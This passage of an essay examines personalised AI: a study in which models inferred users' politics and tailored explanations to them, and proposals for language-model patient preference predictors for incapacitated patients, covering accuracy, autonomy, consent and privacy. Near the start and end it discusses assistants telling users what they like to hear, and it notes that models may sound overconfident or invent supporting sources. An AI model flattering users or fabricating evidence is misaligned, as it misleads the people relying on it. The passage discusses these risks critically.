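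In a second test, two models explained political topics, and participants rated how far the explanations reflected their own views. GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred the political views of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. When a model had inferred someone's views accurately, its explanations reflected those views more closely, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

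An assistant can become a worse adviser because its model of the user is accurate. If it correctly infers Carla's politics, it could show her the best arguments she hasn't heard, or it could tell her the news the way she likes it. She would probably give the second a higher rating right after reading it.

### Deciding for a patient who can't answer

Patients often lose the ability to decide for themselves, and medical ethicists have argued for decades about how others should decide for them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered severe brain damage after her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

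In many countries, her family should use substituted judgment, which means choosing as she would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, and a moral claim, that others should decide the same way. A prediction can help only with the factual question. The main alternative is the best-interests standard, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* defines as choosing whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being.

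In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their characteristics and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely someone like S is to want to continue tube feeding. Like a demographic persona, the model could be accurate for women like S in general but still be wrong about her.

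Earp and colleagues' personalised version would be a language model fine-tuned on S's own emails, posts and medical records, along with any questionnaires she had answered about treatment. It would predict her medical decisions, how sure she would be of them, and how she would want others to decide for her, including how much say her family should have. The prediction could be right even if S differed from other women her age, and the model could respond to situations that no survey had covered. It might also relieve relatives of some of the burden of deciding, and it could help patients who have no relatives.

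### How well relatives and models predict patients

The case for a predictor depends partly on relatives being bad at predicting what a patient would want. Researchers usually test relatives by giving them and the patient the same hypothetical scenarios separately. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of people and 151 scenarios. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review for the claim that relatives' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median of 71% across its studies, so 68% looks more like a typical figure than a ceiling.

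It's unclear whether earlier conversations make relatives' predictions more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* reports that they may not help significantly, but a 1994 study in the dementia review linked them to a 29% increase in accuracy.

Earp and colleagues say that relatives do only slightly better than chance. But chance is a poor comparison when most patients want the same thing, as *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* shows with 200 pairs and four stroke scenarios. In the first scenario, 195 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug, and 195 relatives predicted that they would. The relatives were right in 96% of cases, but always predicting "yes" would have been right in 97.5%. The study therefore also reports kappa, which measures agreement beyond what these proportions would produce by chance:

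expected agreement = 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951

kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Across all four scenarios, relatives were right 76.5% of the time, yet kappa was never higher than 0.18.

The first working predictor needs the same scrutiny. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to train three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographics, one used the kind of data found in health records, and one used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

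About 65% of older people in the Swiss part of that survey wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, always predicting "yes" would have come within about five points of the best model. The demographic model's success against partners supports Rid and Wendler's proposal more directly than it supports the personalised proposal, because none of the models was trained on a patient's own writings.

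No published test of the personalised version seems to exist yet. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they are still working on a prototype. They point instead to Park and colleagues' digital twins, and argue that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives manage. But the 85% isn't comparable with the relatives' 68%, because it is a normalised accuracy rather than the share of answers the twins got right, and the questions weren't about treatment.

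A language model is not necessarily the best tool for predicting a person's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's own moral choices about allocating kidneys. The examples hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy in one version of the task and 76% in another.

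Average accuracy doesn't show whether doctors should act on a prediction about S. Suppose that wrongly letting her die is four times as bad as wrongly continuing treatment she would have refused. If p is the probability that she would refuse, stopping is better only when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4, which means p > 0.8

The predictor therefore has to give well-calibrated probabilities. Earp and colleagues (2024) warn that language models can sound confident whether or not they have good evidence, and suggest showing families how uncertain each prediction is. But the number four in this calculation is a value judgment, and S might have chosen a different number.

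### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

The problem with even a correct prediction about S is that she didn't make the decision herself. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which surveyed German doctors, distinguishes two ideas of autonomy. The first is sovereignty, which requires S to be informed, weigh the options, and form and express her own decision. No prediction helps her do that, but an accurate one can help with the second, authenticity, which requires the decision to fit her preferences.

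The same paper points out that the sovereignty view counts against a relative's guess as much as against a machine's prediction. This is a good reply to anyone who objects only to the machine, but it doesn't make the prediction S's own decision. Other people are still deciding for her, with some evidence of what she wanted.

Some critics of Rid and Wendler's version argue that a decision about S should rest only on reasons she would have recognised, and her age was probably not one of them. The personalised version answers this objection better, but other critics say that a machine can't appreciate her reasons at all. Earp and colleagues reply that a relative who correctly remembers what S said about tube feeding respects her well enough, even without knowing why she said it, and they see no reason to hold a machine to a higher standard.

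Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor, or P4, faces a dilemma. If S wrote something relevant to the decision, her family should read the original, because fine-tuning discards its date and context. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people, and its prediction will still appear to be her view. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find S's statements and show them word for word, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment.

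The dilemma is overstated, because many weak clues can together support a useful prediction even when no single passage answers the question. Park and colleagues' interview twins, for example, kept some of their advantage on questions that the transcripts didn't answer. But Marchegiani is right that a family can't tell from the output which kind of prediction it has received. Earp and colleagues suggest that a model could justify its prediction by citing, say, an email from 1990. However, a language model can invent such an email, so the family would still need the search tool to check.

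The choice S would make may not fit S's deeper values. Earp and colleagues (2026) agree with a critic, Schwan, that the predictor should aim for treatment that fits the patient's deeper values rather than simply predict the patient's choice. For example, they hold that if a morbid fear of needles prevented a patient from consenting to intravenous drugs, doctors shouldn't rule out those drugs for that reason once the patient has lost capacity.

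This answer is reasonable but makes the predictor harder to test. The usual tests compare predictions with people's stated choices, so a predictor that rightly disregarded the fear would be scored as wrong. The answer also makes it easier to dismiss an inconvenient refusal as irrational. Evidence that the patient regarded the fear as an obstacle would be much better than a model's inference that it was one.

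Stated choices can rest on mistakes as well. Only 9.3% of older Swiss respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it. A model could predict everyone's answers perfectly and still recommend what many would reject if they knew the odds. A digital twin might err the other way, because twins' answers tend to reflect more knowledge than the people they represent have.

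Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that avoids some of these problems. While S is still well, the predictor would draft an advance directive, a document that records her wishes about treatment, for her to correct and approve. She would then be making the decision herself, and the prediction would only save her some work. She might still approve a plausible draft without much thought, so the draft should leave the difficult choices open for her to fill in.

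If predictors become accurate, families may find them hard to overrule. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that relatives and doctors might be morally or legally obliged to follow the prediction, even when they think another choice would be better for the patient. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should control how decisions are made. Patients may care less about family involvement. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put it first once they learn that relatives often don't know their preferences. Asking patients in advance how much weight the prediction should have would settle some of these conflicts.

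### Consent, privacy and changes of mind

Ideally, people would choose which data a predictor may use before they lose capacity. For those who haven't, Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper lists four options: obtain consent from a relative, use only public information, go ahead without consent, or don't use the predictor. The paper doesn't recommend one, beyond saying that doctors should follow existing law and ethical standards at first. Consent from a relative is a weak safeguard for S, because her husband and parents disagree.

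Running the model on a local computer would keep S's emails away from technology companies, but not from her family, who might be able to question the model about things she never meant them to know. The people who wrote to her haven't agreed to the use of their messages. Social media posts are less private but may show only the side of her that she wanted others to see.

The choice of method affects whether someone can withdraw consent. Marchegiani notes that fine-tuning spreads the data through a model's parameters, so deleting an email doesn't remove its influence. If the model uses a search tool instead, deleting the email from the collection is enough.

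Everyday assistants also need a working delete button, but having one doesn't prove that people have reviewed what the assistant keeps. Jain and colleagues let participants remove any exchange from the study, and only six did, removing 14 of roughly 3,400 queries. The other participants may have had nothing they wanted to hide, or they may never have reviewed their exchanges.

A person's data also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. As a rough illustration, if 30% of people had reversed a yes-or-no choice since they last stated it, a perfect record of their old choices would match their current ones only 70% of the time, about as often as a relative's prediction would.

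Earp and colleagues point out that a predictor could include data from the weeks before a patient lost capacity, whereas an advance directive may be many years old. But a model that learns from 20 years of messages might give more weight to an old opinion because the person repeated it more often. Developers can keep dates with the data, favour recent statements and ask people to review their profiles. None of these steps can capture a change after someone loses capacity. A person who once dreaded a disability may value life with it more than they expected, and a patient like S can't tell anyone if that happens.

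### Limits on personalisation and who sets them

Some preferences shouldn't determine what a chatbot writes, even if a model predicts them accurately. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, accept that people can legitimately disagree about values and conversational norms, and that learning from each person's feedback may serve them better. But they argue that personalisation needs limits because it also creates risks for individuals and society, including the personalisation tax on safety. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds that personalised content can create echo chambers, and that the benefits may go mainly to people who are already comfortable with technology.

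Kirk and colleagues propose a three-tier framework in which users personalise a model within limits set by organisations and by national or international authorities. For example, a law might forbid chatbots to help anyone build a weapon, and a school might stop its chatbot from writing pupils' essays. Carla could still get short answers under both rules.

But whoever sets the limits has preferences too. A government could classify criticism of itself as unsafe, and a company could do the same with anything that hurts its profits. The people whose values differ most from the rule-makers' would lose the most, and a pooled model may already serve them worst. Some of the relatives in the interview study had similar worries about medicine, where they thought predictors might be biased against minority groups or be used to deny patients expensive care.

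Limits that protect other people are easier to justify than limits that protect Carla from her own preferences. A ban on flattery would mostly override her choices for her own good. She could instead set the rule herself, by telling her assistant to criticise her plans even when she seems to want praise. If she had to wait a day for any change to that instruction, one discouraging answer about her knee wouldn't be enough to make her switch it off.
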